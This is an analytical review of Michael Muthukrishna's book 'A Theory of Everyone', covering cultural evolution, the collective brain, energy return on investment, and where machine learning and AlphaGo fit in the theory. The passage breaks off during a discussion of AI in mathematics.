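# Michael Muthukrishna's "A Theory of Everyone": its argument and its place for AI

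## The book and the theory of cultural evolution behind it

*A Theory of Everyone* is a 2023 book by Michael Muthukrishna about why humans differ from other animals, how societies change, and what policies might follow from knowing this. Muthukrishna trained as an engineer, then took a doctorate in psychology at the University of British Columbia under Joseph Henrich, a leading researcher on cultural evolution. He now teaches economic psychology at the London School of Economics. The book's title is a play on "theory of everything", physicists' term for a single theory that they hope will explain all the fundamental forces.

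The book has two parts. In the first, Muthukrishna sets out a theory of human behaviour and social change. He draws on the science of cultural evolution, which studies how learned beliefs, skills and norms change over generations, and places it within four "laws of life" (energy, innovation, cooperation and evolution). In the second, he assumes the theory is correct and applies it to topics including inequality, government, education and the internet.

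Much of part one covers existing work, as Muthukrishna acknowledges. In a podcast interview with Iona Italia, also titled *A Theory of Everyone*, he described it as an introduction to cultural evolution that readers of Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) might recognise, laid out a little differently and with more emphasis on energy. The mathematical models behind the theory are older than Henrich's book. Muthukrishna's book adds the energy argument, the framework of four laws and the policy proposals in part two. A reader persuaded by Henrich can therefore accept nearly all of the theory described below and still reject those proposals.

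Muthukrishna's boldest claim in part one is that social science is ready to move "from alchemy to chemistry". Newton tried to turn lead into gold because nobody yet had a periodic table to show why chemical reactions could not do it. Psychologists, in Muthukrishna's view, are in the same position because they have found many effects, such as loss aversion (the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain), but have no theory of where each should hold. He told Evan Nesterak, in *Moving Behavioral Science from Alchemy to Chemistry*, that loss aversion ought to appear among poor people, for whom a loss can be catastrophic, while rich people may or may not show it.

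Muthukrishna has given different accounts of how far along this transition is. He told Spencer Greenberg, in *Is there a grand unified theory of everyone?* (2024), that the revolution "has happened", but told Nesterak that the field is still in the alchemy world. Perhaps the theory exists but most researchers do not yet use it. The comparison itself has a larger inconsistency. When Nesterak pressed him on it, Muthukrishna chose biology over physics as the model for behavioural science, because biology supplies the rules by which a system changes without predicting where it will go. That ambition is reasonable, but much more modest than a periodic table.

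### Three lines of information

Muthukrishna bases his argument on dual inheritance theory, which holds that humans inherit both genes and culture, and that each shapes the evolution of the other. Every animal is guided by the genes it inherits and by what it learns through trial and error. Humans also rely heavily on the accumulated know-how of other people. Muthukrishna calls these three sources "lines of information" and later adds machine learning as a fourth.

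Other animals have some culture. Chimpanzees learn from their mothers to crack nuts and to sponge up water with leaves. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Michael Muthukrishna on Developing a Theory of Everyone*, Muthukrishna argued that humans differ in how far they trust what they learn from others, even over their own experience. Most people believe that the Earth is a spheroid circling a star, though they see flat ground and a moving sun every day. Humans depend on this learning even to eat. Their jaws are too weak and their guts too short for a diet of raw food, yet nobody is born knowing how to make a fire.

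Culture evolves because it has the three things evolution requires: variation, transmission and selection. In genetic evolution, mutation supplies the variation, reproduction transmits it, and differences in survival and breeding select among the variants. In culture, people do the same job in different ways, others learn from them, and learners tend to copy whoever seems successful or prestigious, or whatever most people do. Muthukrishna insists that this is literally evolution, not an analogy, because the models extend the mathematics of population genetics to learned traits. A practice can therefore improve over generations without anyone knowing why it works.

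In the 1980s Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson, Marcus Feldman, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and others built models to find out when copying other people is a good strategy. The answer depends on how fast the environment changes. If it barely changes, genetic evolution can adapt people to it, as it has adapted human skin colour to the sunlight at each latitude. If it changes constantly, what parents learned is already out of date, and individuals do better by experimenting. Copying works best between these extremes, when older people's knowledge is still mostly right and learning from them is much easier than finding out for oneself. Muthukrishna's example is a drought that returns every few decades, which only a grandmother remembers how to survive.

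A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose the right behaviour brings a benefit *b*, finding it alone reduces that benefit by *c*, and the environment changes between generations with probability *u*. Someone who experiments gets *b* − *c*. Someone who copies a well-adapted parent avoids the loss *c* and gets (1 − *u*)*b* on average. Copying does better when *ub* is smaller than *c*, that is, when change is rare enough or the loss from experimenting is large enough. But if *u* is close to zero for thousands of generations, natural selection has time to make the behaviour innate, which leaves little to learn.

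Muthukrishna told Greenberg that climate records from ice cores later turned out to fit these models. By his account, the climate was first highly unstable, which would favour big brains good at individual learning, and then varied moderately over about the length of a generation, just as humans emerged. This is suggestive, but it is one match in timing for one species, and many other animals lived through the same climate without building up anything like human culture. Muthukrishna's own work with Henrich lists further conditions for the human path, including accurate copying, ancestors who were already clever, and large, well-connected groups.

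### Copying and the puzzle box

Accurate copying is the condition that researchers can most easily test, and the book relies on a well-known experiment. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, studied 12 young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary and 16 children aged three and four at Scottish nurseries. A human demonstrator poked a tool into a hole in the top of a box, then into a hole in the front, and pulled out a reward. The poke in the top did nothing because a barrier blocked the tool. Onlookers could see this when the box was clear but not when it was opaque. Each participant tried both boxes, and half started with the opaque one.

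Horner and Whiten measured the share of tool insertions that went into the useless top hole. The medians were:

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 75–80% | 75–80% |

The chimpanzees dropped the useless step once they could see it was useless, and those that began with the clear box mostly left it out afterwards. The children kept it in every time, even though the experimenter had left the room and told them to get the sticker however they liked.

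Muthukrishna reads this as the secret of human success: people follow recipes they do not fully understand, and benefit because the recipes contain more knowledge than any one person could work out. "We're smart 'cause we're dumb", as Muthukrishna put it to Carroll. The experiment supports half of this, by showing that young children copy faithfully where chimpanzees skip useless steps. It does not show that the children failed to understand the box. Horner and Whiten thought that children of this age had enough causal knowledge to spot the useless step, and suggested that they copied it because they took it to be deliberate. In an earlier study by other researchers, three-year-olds left out a mistaken action when the demonstrator said "Oops". So the children may have been copying despite understanding, which looks more like learning a custom than like trusting a recipe. The experiment also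 does not show that chimpanzees cannot imitate, since they imitated rather well when they could not see inside the box. Both species watched a human, which may have given the children an advantage.

Later work has mostly upheld the basic contrast. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had a confederate pose as a visitor. Most onlookers, including adults, copied every needless action without knowing they were in an experiment. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review largely critical of claims for human uniqueness, still finds no evidence that apes copy actions they can see to be irrelevant. But the habit varies among humans. When Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, gave a similar task to Aka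 hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic, the children copied needless actions at one of the lowest rates on record. If culture affects how much children over-copy, the tendency cannot simply be a fixed human instinct on which culture is built.

### The collective brain

Faithful copying preserves what people know but does not explain where new ideas come from. For that, the book relies on *Innovation in the collective brain*, in which Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that inventions come less from rare geniuses than from a whole society of people learning from one another, much as thoughts come from networks of neurons and not from any single cell. They name luck, the recombination of existing ideas and small improvements as the main sources of innovation. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Newton and Leibniz arrived at calculus at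 roughly the same time, as one would expect if the ideas it built on were already in circulation. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that these cases are hand-picked and that nobody has checked a random sample of inventions.

The more rigorous part of the argument is a model that Henrich published in 2004. In each generation, *N* people try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most fall short, typically by an amount α. But the results scatter, with a spread β, and now and then someone overshoots and becomes the person whom everyone copies next. With the bell-like, right-skewed distribution that Henrich chose, average skill changes in each generation by

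−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill grows when this is positive and decays when it is negative. The group needs about 83 people to keep its skill from declining if α is five times β, and about 227 if α is six times β. A group that shrinks below the threshold loses its hardest skills first, since simpler ones are easier to copy.

*N* is sociality, the number of people from whom one can learn, which grows with population and with contact between groups. Patient teachers, long childhoods, writing and print make transmission more faithful, which lowers α. β is the variety of results, which depends on how much deviation a society tolerates. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a comparison of 68 countries in which a wider spread of values and beliefs went with more innovation. The factors can work against each other. If everybody is connected to everybody, they all copy the same few stars and variety falls.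 Muthukrishna and Henrich think that real societies are still far from that point.

The formula also shows that population size alone has a weak effect. Because *N* enters as a logarithm, doubling the population adds only about 0.7β per generation, whether the group has a hundred members or a million.

Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues tested the idea in the laboratory in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, using chains of ten "generations". Each newcomer learned an image-editing task from either one or five members of the previous generation. Skill improved over the generations only in the chains where newcomers learned from five people. These newcomers drew most on the best performer but also borrowed from the next best. A second experiment examined how skill is lost, starting with people trained to tie difficult knots. Skill declined faster and ended at a lower level when each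 newcomer learned from one person rather than five.

Other results point the other way. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes after seeing planes from the previous generation. Flight distance improved over the generations when each person had one example to learn from, but not when they had two or four, perhaps because more examples overloaded their memory. Read and Andersson, in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019), object to the model itself. They argue that it works only if one assumes implausibly high levels of skill, and that environmental risk drives people to make complex tools because they need the tools to work efficiently. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* calls the link between population and toolkits "prominent yet highly debated", and notes that it may hold better for food-producing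 societies than for hunter-gatherers. The claim that people learn hard skills better from several people seems fairly safe. But the book needs the broader claim that bigger societies are in general more inventive, which is a good hypothesis with mixed evidence.

### Culture as software

Muthukrishna often compares genes to hardware and culture to the software running on it. The most striking evidence offered for how deep the software goes is the Coffer illusion, a black-and-white pattern that people can see as rectangles or as circles. Muthukrishna and colleagues showed it to people in Britain and the United States, in a Namibian town, and in traditional villages of the Himba people, who tend to live in round huts. They asked what each person saw, and then whether the person could see any other shapes. blue News' *What you see reveals where you come from* (2025) gives the breakdown:

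| What people saw | UK and US | Namibian town | Namibian villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only rectangles | 81% | about 1% (the remainder) | under 2% |
| Rectangles, then circles | about 17% | 13% | under 3% |
| Circles, then rectangles | 3% | 67% | 48% |
| Only circles | none | 19% | 48% |

These differences are enormous by the standards of psychology. The team reported them in a preprint, *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, which had not yet appeared in a journal when it drew press attention in mid-2025. The team suggests that people who grow up among right angles become quick to see rectangles. Muthukrishna told Nesterak that the cause is unknown and that the data merely fit this idea.

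In the 1960s researchers used this idea to explain why some non-Western groups seemed less prone to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this explanation is almost certainly false. Animals fall for the illusion, it works with curves and dots in place of straight lines, and children blind from birth experience it soon after surgery gives them sight. Amir and Firestone also find the original cross-cultural data inconsistent, and they apply much of their argument to several other classic illusions. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, including Muthukrishna, replied in *Beyond Muller-Lyer* with results from a wider set of illusions, on which rural Namibians and British and American participants again differed profoundly.

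Amir and Firestone's evidence does not refute the Coffer result, because the two illusions work differently. The Müller-Lyer figure makes people misjudge length, whereas the Coffer pattern really does contain both shapes, and half of the villagers found the rectangles when asked to look again. Much of the difference may therefore lie in what people notice first, and even sceptics accept that culture can guide attention. But the result does not show that architecture causes the difference, since townspeople and villagers also differ in schooling and much else. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* cautions that it would take more research to attribute the difference to the shape of people's houses.

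Even if the houses do explain it, the Coffer illusion is an odd example of cultural software, because nobody teaches a child to see rectangles. The child's visual system would be adjusting to surroundings that culture built, which is individual learning. Counting fits the metaphor better. Some small societies count "one, two, three, many", and Muthukrishna argues that people elsewhere learned to count higher by using fingers and stones as mental models. Stones don't help with negative numbers, which the eighteenth-century mathematician Francis Maseres still found objectionable. Today young children learn them from a number line on a classroom wall.

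## The four laws of life and the case for more energy

Muthukrishna claims that the energy available to a society limits what its people can do together, however much they know. This claim is part of his four laws of life, which he says apply to everything from bacteria to businesses. He briefly defines each law in a podcast interview, the John Templeton Foundation's *The Four Key Ingredients for Life*.

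Under the law of energy, living things compete for energy, and the excess (what remains after subtracting the energy used to get it) limits how much life there can be and how complex it can become. *Destiny of Earth*, Quillette's review of the book, explains that early organisms released about ten times as much energy from their food once they began to use oxygen, and that complex life followed. The social equivalent is the Industrial Revolution, when coal gave people far more power than muscles and horses had.

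The law of innovation is that living things compete by doing more with the energy they have. A predator that catches the same prey with less effort will outcompete one that wastes energy. In human technology, LED bulbs have beaten incandescent bulbs because they give the same light and lose much less energy as heat.

The law of cooperation is that individuals work together at the scale that brings each of them the most benefit. The cells of an animal get more by forming one body than by living separately. Someone starting a business similarly weighs whether to work alone, find a co-founder or hire a hundred people.

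The law of evolution is that variation, transmission and selection produce these arrangements, usually without anyone designing them. Animals evolved from single cells this way, and limits on royal power emerged through the same process. People remember Magna Carta but not the earlier attempts to constrain kings that failed.

### How energy sets the scale of cooperation

The law of cooperation matters most to the book's politics. Biologists explain cooperation in several ways: people help their relatives, return favours, and trust strangers who have a good reputation. In the second half of his Behavioral Scientist interview with Nesterak, *Understanding Energy Is Essential to Understanding Ourselves*, Muthukrishna argued that these mechanisms undermine one another. A president who gives a contract to a son harms the country by helping a relative, and a manager who hires a friend harms the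 firm by returning a favour. On this view, corruption is small-scale cooperation prevailing over large-scale cooperation, and we need to explain why large-scale cooperation ever succeeds.

To study this, Muthukrishna and colleagues built models based on the stag hunt, a game in which each hunter can catch a hare alone or join others to catch a stag. Suppose a hare is worth 2, and four hunters together can catch a stag worth 20. Each gets 5 by joining, so they cooperate. If the stag's value falls to 6, each share falls to 1.5 and everyone does better hunting hares. Muthukrishna says that almost nothing in the models moved groups to a larger scale except capturing more energy, which corresponds to a bigger stag in the game.

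The game also shows why energy might not be enough. Even when the stag is worth 20, a hunter who expects the others to chase hares should chase hares too. Muthukrishna accepts this and gives the example of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where energy is plentiful but a small elite and foreign companies take the benefits. He therefore calls abundant energy a prerequisite for a peaceful, prosperous society.

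When cooperation grows, more people learn from one another and the collective brain produces more inventions. Some of these make better use of energy, and a few give access to a new source, which allows cooperation to grow again.

Muthukrishna counts three breakthroughs of this kind. The first was cooking with fire, which broke food down before people ate it, so they got more calories from the same food and their brains could grow. The second was farming, which he treats as a kind of solar technology because it concentrated sunlight into crops close to home, and people no longer had to walk long distances for food. Farming populations grew and pushed hunter-gatherers onto land that was no good for crops. The third was fossil fuels, the remains of organisms that stored sunlight millions of years ago. Fossil fuels run engines, but they also help feed people. Factories use natural gas to turn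 nitrogen from the air into fertiliser, and Muthukrishna estimates that about half of the people alive today depend on that fertiliser.

Before fossil fuels, each boom ended as the economist Thomas Malthus would have expected. Population grew until there was no more energy per person than before the boom, and groups went back to fighting over a limited supply. Muthukrishna thinks the fossil-fuel boom is now ending for a further reason: extracting the fuels takes more and more energy.

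### The falling ceiling

Muthukrishna uses a measure called energy return on investment (EROI), which is the energy obtained from a source divided by the energy used to obtain it. A cheetah that burns more calories chasing its prey than it gets from eating it has an EROI below 1 and will starve. Muthukrishna told Carroll that one barrel of oil was enough to find about 1,000 more in 1919, 100 in 1951 and 5 in 2010.

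Those figures look catastrophic, but most of the fall makes little difference. If a source returns *E* units of energy for every unit spent, the share left over for everything else is

1 − 1/*E*

The share of energy left over is 99.9% when *E* is 1,000, 99% when it is 100, and 80% when it is 5. A 200-fold fall in the return, from 1,000 to 5, therefore cuts the energy left over by only about a fifth. The losses become severe at very low returns, with half of the energy left at a return of 2 and none at 1.

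Muthukrishna calls the limit set by excess energy the "energy ceiling". The floor is the least energy that a society's activities require, and the "space of the possible" lies between the two. Better technology lowers the floor, but he argues that it cannot do so forever, since keeping a house warm will always take some minimum number of joules. (Heating is a poor example, because better insulation can keep reducing heat loss.) If the ceiling falls while the floor stops falling, the space shrinks. AIPT, a pop-culture site, quotes the book as claiming on this basis that "every major civilization has been crushed by a falling energy ceiling". His argument about the present does not require a claim this sweeping.

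It does need evidence that the ceiling is falling, and returns on discovering oil are weak evidence for that. Muthukrishna's numbers closely match American data for oil and gas from Guilford, Hall and colleagues (2011), in *A New Long Term Assessment of Energy Return on Investment (EROI)*, who also calculated the return on producing the fuel:

| Year | Return on discovery | Return on production | Share left over after production |
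|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 1,229 | 16 | 94% |
| 1954 | 61 | 24 | 96% |
| 1972 | 12 | 20 | 95% |
| 1982 | 3 | 8 | 87% |
| 2007 | 5 | 11 | 91% |

The two returns differ so much because a discovery is fuel that companies have located, whereas production is fuel that they have pumped. In 2007 the American industry produced over 13 times as much energy as it discovered. Exploration used energy equal to a fifth of the new finds, but only about 1.5% of that year's output. Poor returns on discovery are a warning that today's fields may be hard to replace, but they do not mean that a society already uses a fifth of its energy to find more.

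The timing also fits the theory poorly, because nearly all of the collapse in discovery came before 1972, while Americans were getting much richer. The early figures are rough, too. Guilford and colleagues had no direct record of the energy used in exploration, so they assumed it was always 16% of the industry's total, a share they took from companies' spending between 1992 and 2006. They also expected American petroleum supplies to keep shrinking however much companies invested, but in the John Templeton Foundation interview in January 2025, Muthukrishna cited the country's new position as a net energy exporter as grounds for optimism.

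The other metrics don't all look like the one for oil discovery, although Muthukrishna also told Carroll that they do. *Long-Term Estimates of the Energy-Return-on-Investment*, which infers worldwide returns from prices, finds that the returns on oil and gas peaked in the 1930s and 1940s. But it suggests that the return on coal, the fuel that started the Industrial Revolution, had not peaked by 2012. In *Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels*, Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues (2024) measured fuel as it reaches the customer, for example as petrol at the pump. Measured this way, the worldwide return on fossil fuels fell from 9.6 in 1971 to 8.5 in 2020, so the share of energy left over fell from about 90% to 88%. When they counted only the energy that does something useful, such as moving a car, the return rose from 2.9 to 3.5 because engines and other devices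 had become more efficient. Their estimates leave out the energy that goes into building the industry's equipment, so the true returns are somewhat lower.

World energy supply rose 1.7% in 2025 to a record of more than 600 exajoules, and every major source reached a new high, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. World population grows by less than 1% a year. So it is hard to defend Muthukrishna's statement to Carroll that the excess energy available to each person has shrunk, at least for the world as a whole, though it may be true in particular countries. He has a stronger case that fossil fuels are finite and that a society should find replacements before it is forced to.

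### From scarcity to conflict

Muthukrishna argues that less energy makes people hostile to one another because it moves them from positive-sum to zero-sum conditions. When an economy is growing, conditions are positive-sum. A neighbour's successful pizza business is a sign that there is money in pizza, and the sensible response is to open another. In a fixed, zero-sum market, every customer the neighbour wins is one that someone else loses, and it starts to make sense to burn down the neighbour's shop.

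In *A Blueprint for a Better Future Based on Cultural Evolution*, Muthukrishna compares the energy supply to a bus service. If a bus comes every five minutes, people in the queue grumble about rich passengers with special passes and groups who let their friends in ahead, but put up with it. If the buses slow to one an hour and then one a day, the grumbling turns ugly. Scarcity makes existing class, ethnic and regional divisions matter.

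As evidence, Muthukrishna told the John Templeton Foundation that people in Uganda resent refugees who put pressure on already crowded schools and hospitals, but welcome them when investment arrives with them. The book also tells a longer story, which he read aloud on Italia's *Podcast #264* (2024). In it, drought in Syria drove farmers into cities that could not support them. Protest became civil war, refugees reached Europe, right-wing populists gained support, and the crisis may have tipped the Brexit referendum.

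The Ugandan example supports the psychology well, but it is about a shortage of places in schools and hospitals rather than energy, and the Syrian story begins with a lack of rain. Muthukrishna would reply that energy lies behind other shortages, because a society with unlimited energy could make all the fresh water it wanted. That is true in principle, but it doesn't show that falling returns on energy caused the Syrian war or the populism that followed.

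The link is also difficult to test, because Muthukrishna allows that merely perceiving scarcity can set people against one another. If so, politicians or social media could produce polarisation in a country with plenty of energy, and more energy might not cure it. The United States, for example, exports energy and remains bitterly divided. Muthukrishna can answer that societies take time to recover, as the stag-hunt model allows, but he would then need to say how long recovery takes.

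Income inequality is a competing explanation for the decline in upward mobility. Muthukrishna told Carroll that the American dream died in the early 1970s, around the time of the oil crisis, when people's chances of becoming better off than their parents fell to about even. Robert Antonucci, commenting on the episode's web page, pointed out that average income kept rising after that. The typical person's income flattened because more of the gains went to the rich. Muthukrishna worries about inequality and proposes taxes on land to reduce it, but he treats energy as the deeper cause. Antonucci's point suggests that inequality alone could explain much of the decline.

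### Degrowth and the stable society

If scarcity causes conflict, deliberately shrinking the economy is dangerous. Advocates of degrowth want rich countries to produce and consume less to protect the environment. Muthukrishna calls this "nonsense", because it would return people to a world in which one person's gain is another's loss. He also thinks it would harm the environment, since countries that worry about food and hospitals have little to spare for conservation. Guilford and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from the decline in oil returns that Americans must adjust by using less. Charles Hall, who devised EROI and co-wrote that study, nevertheless endorsed Muthukrishna's book in a blurb that World of Books reproduces.

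Carroll suggested to Muthukrishna that the dangerous periods may be the transitions, and that a society with a steady supply of energy could settle into a stable and fairly equal abundance. Muthukrishna replied that such a society would be "invadable", a term from evolutionary game theory, where a way of life is stable only if a rare newcomer with a different strategy cannot do better. He argued that someone in a contented society would eventually want a little more than the neighbours. That attitude would spread if it brought more wealth or power, and if the whole society resisted, a more ambitious society would overtake it.

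Muthukrishna supports this with the example of hunter-gatherers. He sees the egalitarianism of some groups as an adaptation to zero-sum conditions, not as human nature. In his model, groups in these conditions either destroy themselves in cycles of conflict or force everyone to be equal. Equality keeps the peace but removes the reason to produce more, and larger farming societies then outcompete the egalitarian groups.

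This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on everyone deciding they have enough, but it is less persuasive against Carroll's actual suggestion. Invasion succeeds only if wanting more brings an advantage, and laws and taxes can change whether it does. Muthukrishna himself says Europe redistributes more and innovates less than the United States, yet still benefits from American drugs and technology. That looks like a more equal society surviving alongside a more competitive one. His reply also creates a difficulty for his own solution, because if people always want more than their neighbours, no fixed amount of energy will satisfy them, and peace depends on the supply growing indefinitely.

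### Nuclear or solar

Muthukrishna wants societies to build nuclear power stations now and to work towards fusion, which would release energy by joining atomic nuclei, as the sun does. He told the John Templeton Foundation that the EROI of nuclear power is "off the charts" and that hydropower also does well where there are big rivers. He rates wind lower because making and installing turbines takes so much steel and fossil fuel, and he places solar in between.

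Bayesian Investor's blog post *Book review* shares the desire for abundant energy but argues that EROI is the wrong way to choose between sources. A power station uses up labour, materials and money as well as energy, and the reviewer sees no good reason to count energy above the rest. The reviewer judged solar probably a little better than nuclear on ordinary return on investment for at least the next decade.

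The arithmetic of EROI supports this objection. Suppose one power station returns 50 units of energy for each unit spent and another returns 10. The first leaves 98% of its output for other uses and the second 90%. If electricity from the second is 10% cheaper to produce, it delivers more usable energy for the same money. EROI is still useful for identifying sources whose returns are close to 1, because they supply little or no net energy however much they are subsidized. Above about 10, other costs are likely to matter more than EROI.

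Solar's energy return appears to be well above the danger zone. Aramendia and colleagues calculated that renewable electricity needs a return of only about 4.6 to provide as much useful energy as today's mix of fossil fuels, because electric devices waste less energy. Even the lowest estimates they found for solar and wind were higher than this, and on average renewables stayed ahead after they allowed for storage and for power wasted when supply exceeds demand. The return renewables need to match fossil fuels varies by use. It is just 2.4 for road transport but 14.3 for low-temperature heating, where burning gas is already efficient. The comparison also combines different methods, and some published figures for renewables probably omit part of the energy used to make the equipment.

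Muthukrishna's preferred energy mix includes solar alongside nuclear power and natural gas, and he told Carroll that solar would have the right numbers "if we solve the battery problem". Solar has grown very quickly since the book came out. It generated about 2,800 terawatt-hours in 2025, more than double its 2022 output and over 8% of the world's electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The International Energy Agency found in its *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) that solar met more than a quarter of the year's growth in total energy demand, the first time a modern renewable source had contributed the largest share.

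Batteries are catching up. The world added 108 gigawatts of battery storage in 2025, about 40% more than the year before, according to the solar trade site TaiyangNews. The think tank Ember, quoted in CleanTechnica (2026), says batteries are only "beginning" to provide flexibility at scale. Gigawatts measure how much power batteries can deliver at one moment, not how long they can deliver it, and storing solar power from noon to evening is much easier than storing it from summer to winter. Muthukrishna also worries about materials, since Chile, Australia and China hold most of the world's lithium reserves. The battery problem is therefore partly solved, and nuclear power may still be valuable for dark winters, but the evidence since 2023 favours Bayesian Investor's forecast over a strategy that puts nuclear power first.

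### Are they laws?

One can accept the case for more energy without accepting that it follows from four laws of life. In his Religion & Liberty review, *An Energetic Theory for the Future of Humanity*, Brian Padden, a physics teacher trained in the philosophy of science, objects that Muthukrishna never shows that the four laws are necessary or sufficient, and never compares them with rival theories. Energy may explain why hunters band together to kill a stag, but showing that it is central to literature or fashion would be much harder.

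Life clearly needs energy, but it is harder to explain why there should be four laws rather than two or ten. Muthukrishna, quoted by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, describes evolution as shaping the other three. This suggests that evolution produces innovation and cooperation when energy is limited, which would make them important patterns but not separate laws.

Muthukrishna told Carroll that he meant the laws as "lenses" through which to view the world, not as laws like Newton's. This fits the preference for biology over physics that he expressed to Nesterak. It also answers the complaint that the laws make no precise predictions, but it does little to answer Padden. A lens can be useful without being the only one or the best one, and finding out whether it is requires comparing it with others.

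It is also somewhat unclear whether the laws describe what happens or recommend what to do. If they have governed life for billions of years, nobody can break them, and it seems odd to urge governments to apply them. Muthukrishna answers that policy works like engineering. Engineers cannot change the laws of physics, but they build better machines by knowing them. He told Nesterak that his proposals come from combining the theory with present conditions, and that a different history would have led him to different proposals. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't settle which goals to pursue. Even if the law of cooperation correctly predicts that a shrinking economy will cause conflict, people still have to decide how much conflict they would risk to limit climate change.

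The law of cooperation most needs testing, because so much of the book's politics depends on it. Muthukrishna says that people settle at the scale of cooperation that benefits them most, except where they are stuck at a worse one, and that exception could explain away almost any result. A more testable version would predict that when excess energy per person falls, countries become more divided within a specified number of years, even after allowing for inequality and slow economic growth.

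## Where artificial intelligence fits in the theory

Muthukrishna adds machine learning to the theory as a fourth source of guidance for behaviour, alongside genes, culture and individual experience. He calls it "the missing line of information" and "the combination of cultural and individual learning" in a passage quoted in AIPT's *‘Theory of Everyone’ is paradoxically narrow-minded*. The passage comes from the book's chapter on governance, which also discusses organisations run by software on a blockchain.

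AI has a small place in the book. Muthukrishna told Greenberg that part two covers how to "work with AI", but none of the chapters he listed for Carroll has AI as its main subject. They deal with reuniting humanity, governance, inequality, creativity, the internet and becoming brighter. Most of the evidence bearing on the idea comes from other people, and some of it is much newer than the book.

### How a machine combines two kinds of learning

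Muthukrishna told Greenberg that he thinks of the three older lines as learning systems for different delays in feedback. Natural selection handles the longest, such as the decades between childhood sunlight and cancer. Individual learning works when feedback comes quickly, as when a berry makes someone sick, and culture covers the delays in between.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns first from culture. During training it predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the predictions more accurate. The text contains recipes, proofs and arguments that people have built up over centuries, so a model has to absorb much of that know-how to predict it well. Developers often add a second stage, closer to individual learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.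 People use the model's output, and anything valuable in it can pass back into culture.

In a 2024 lecture at the University of New South Wales (transcript in UNSW Centre for Ideas, *Michael Muthukrishna*, 2024), Muthukrishna said AI lets people search the whole cultural record for information and new combinations of ideas. That would make it a powerful addition to the collective brain, because many inventions recombine old ones.

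In human cultural learning, however, people choose whom to copy and favour those who seem successful. The first stage of a model's training has no such preference built in, and whatever appears most often in the text has the most influence. The nearest human equivalent is copying the majority. Developers reintroduce selection when they filter the text and reward better answers, but then a few companies make the choices that millions of separate learners used to make.

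It is also unclear why a combination of two lines should count as a new one, since children also combine culture with trial and error. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans see large models less as agents than as a technology for organising what people know, like markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses the knowledge and wishes of many buyers and sellers into one number. It loses most of the detail, but people can act on it, and it influences what they do next. If language models work similarly, they are a new part of the cultural line, and the theory doesn't need a fourth line.

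If AI only condensed existing knowledge, it would help ideas spread but would rarely produce ideas new to the culture, whereas a separate line of information should sometimes find things that neither tradition nor a lifetime of experience would have revealed.

### What happened in Go

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, fits Muthukrishna's description well because it combined tradition with trial and error. According to Founding Fuel's *As machines become more intelligent they also become unpredictable*, it learned from more than 30 million moves by expert players and then played millions of games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game, which experts found very strange, was one that traditional play had missed.

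AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, is a problem for the "combination" account. The program, which DeepMind announced in 2017, began with random play and learned only from games against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The result shows that a program could surpass centuries of human play without studying any of it. It does not prove that human games had held AlphaGo back, because DeepMind had also improved the program's design.

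Muthukrishna could reply that the rules of Go are themselves cultural, as are computers. That is true, but it would make every machine a combination of cultural and individual learning. The models of cultural evolution suggest a better answer. In the simple model of copying described earlier, experimenting has a cost *c*, and copying gives the full benefit *b* unless the environment has changed. Suppose instead that the environment stays the same but the traditional way of doing things is imperfect and brings only *t*. An experimenter who finds the best way gets *b* − *c*, which beats copying when

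*c* < *b* − *t*

A human player may need years to test a new style of play, so *c* is large and it makes sense to study the masters. A computer can play millions of games against itself, so *c* is tiny and experimenting is worthwhile even if tradition is only slightly wrong. Machine learning should therefore depend most on culture where trials are slow, expensive or hard to judge, and may not need human examples at all where trials are quick, inexpensive and have a clear result.

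People also have to learn how to use what a machine discovers. A brilliant move does little for a player who doesn't know how to follow it up. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million decisions by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to compare the moves with alternatives in 58 billion simulated game patterns. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also made previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became more strongly associated with good play.

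This is good evidence that people can learn from a machine's discoveries. The measure is slightly circular, because a program rates players highly when they have learned to play like programs, but programs are now so much stronger than people that their evaluations are probably the best available. It is unclear how far the result extends beyond Go, because professional players have strong reasons to study and soon find out whether a new idea wins.

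### Where answers are easy to check

If the resources needed for trials matter this much, AI should go furthest beyond inherited knowledge in fields where answers are easy to check. The book does not make this prediction, which extends its theory.

Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. A model can attempt the same proof many times, and training can reinforce the approaches that worked.

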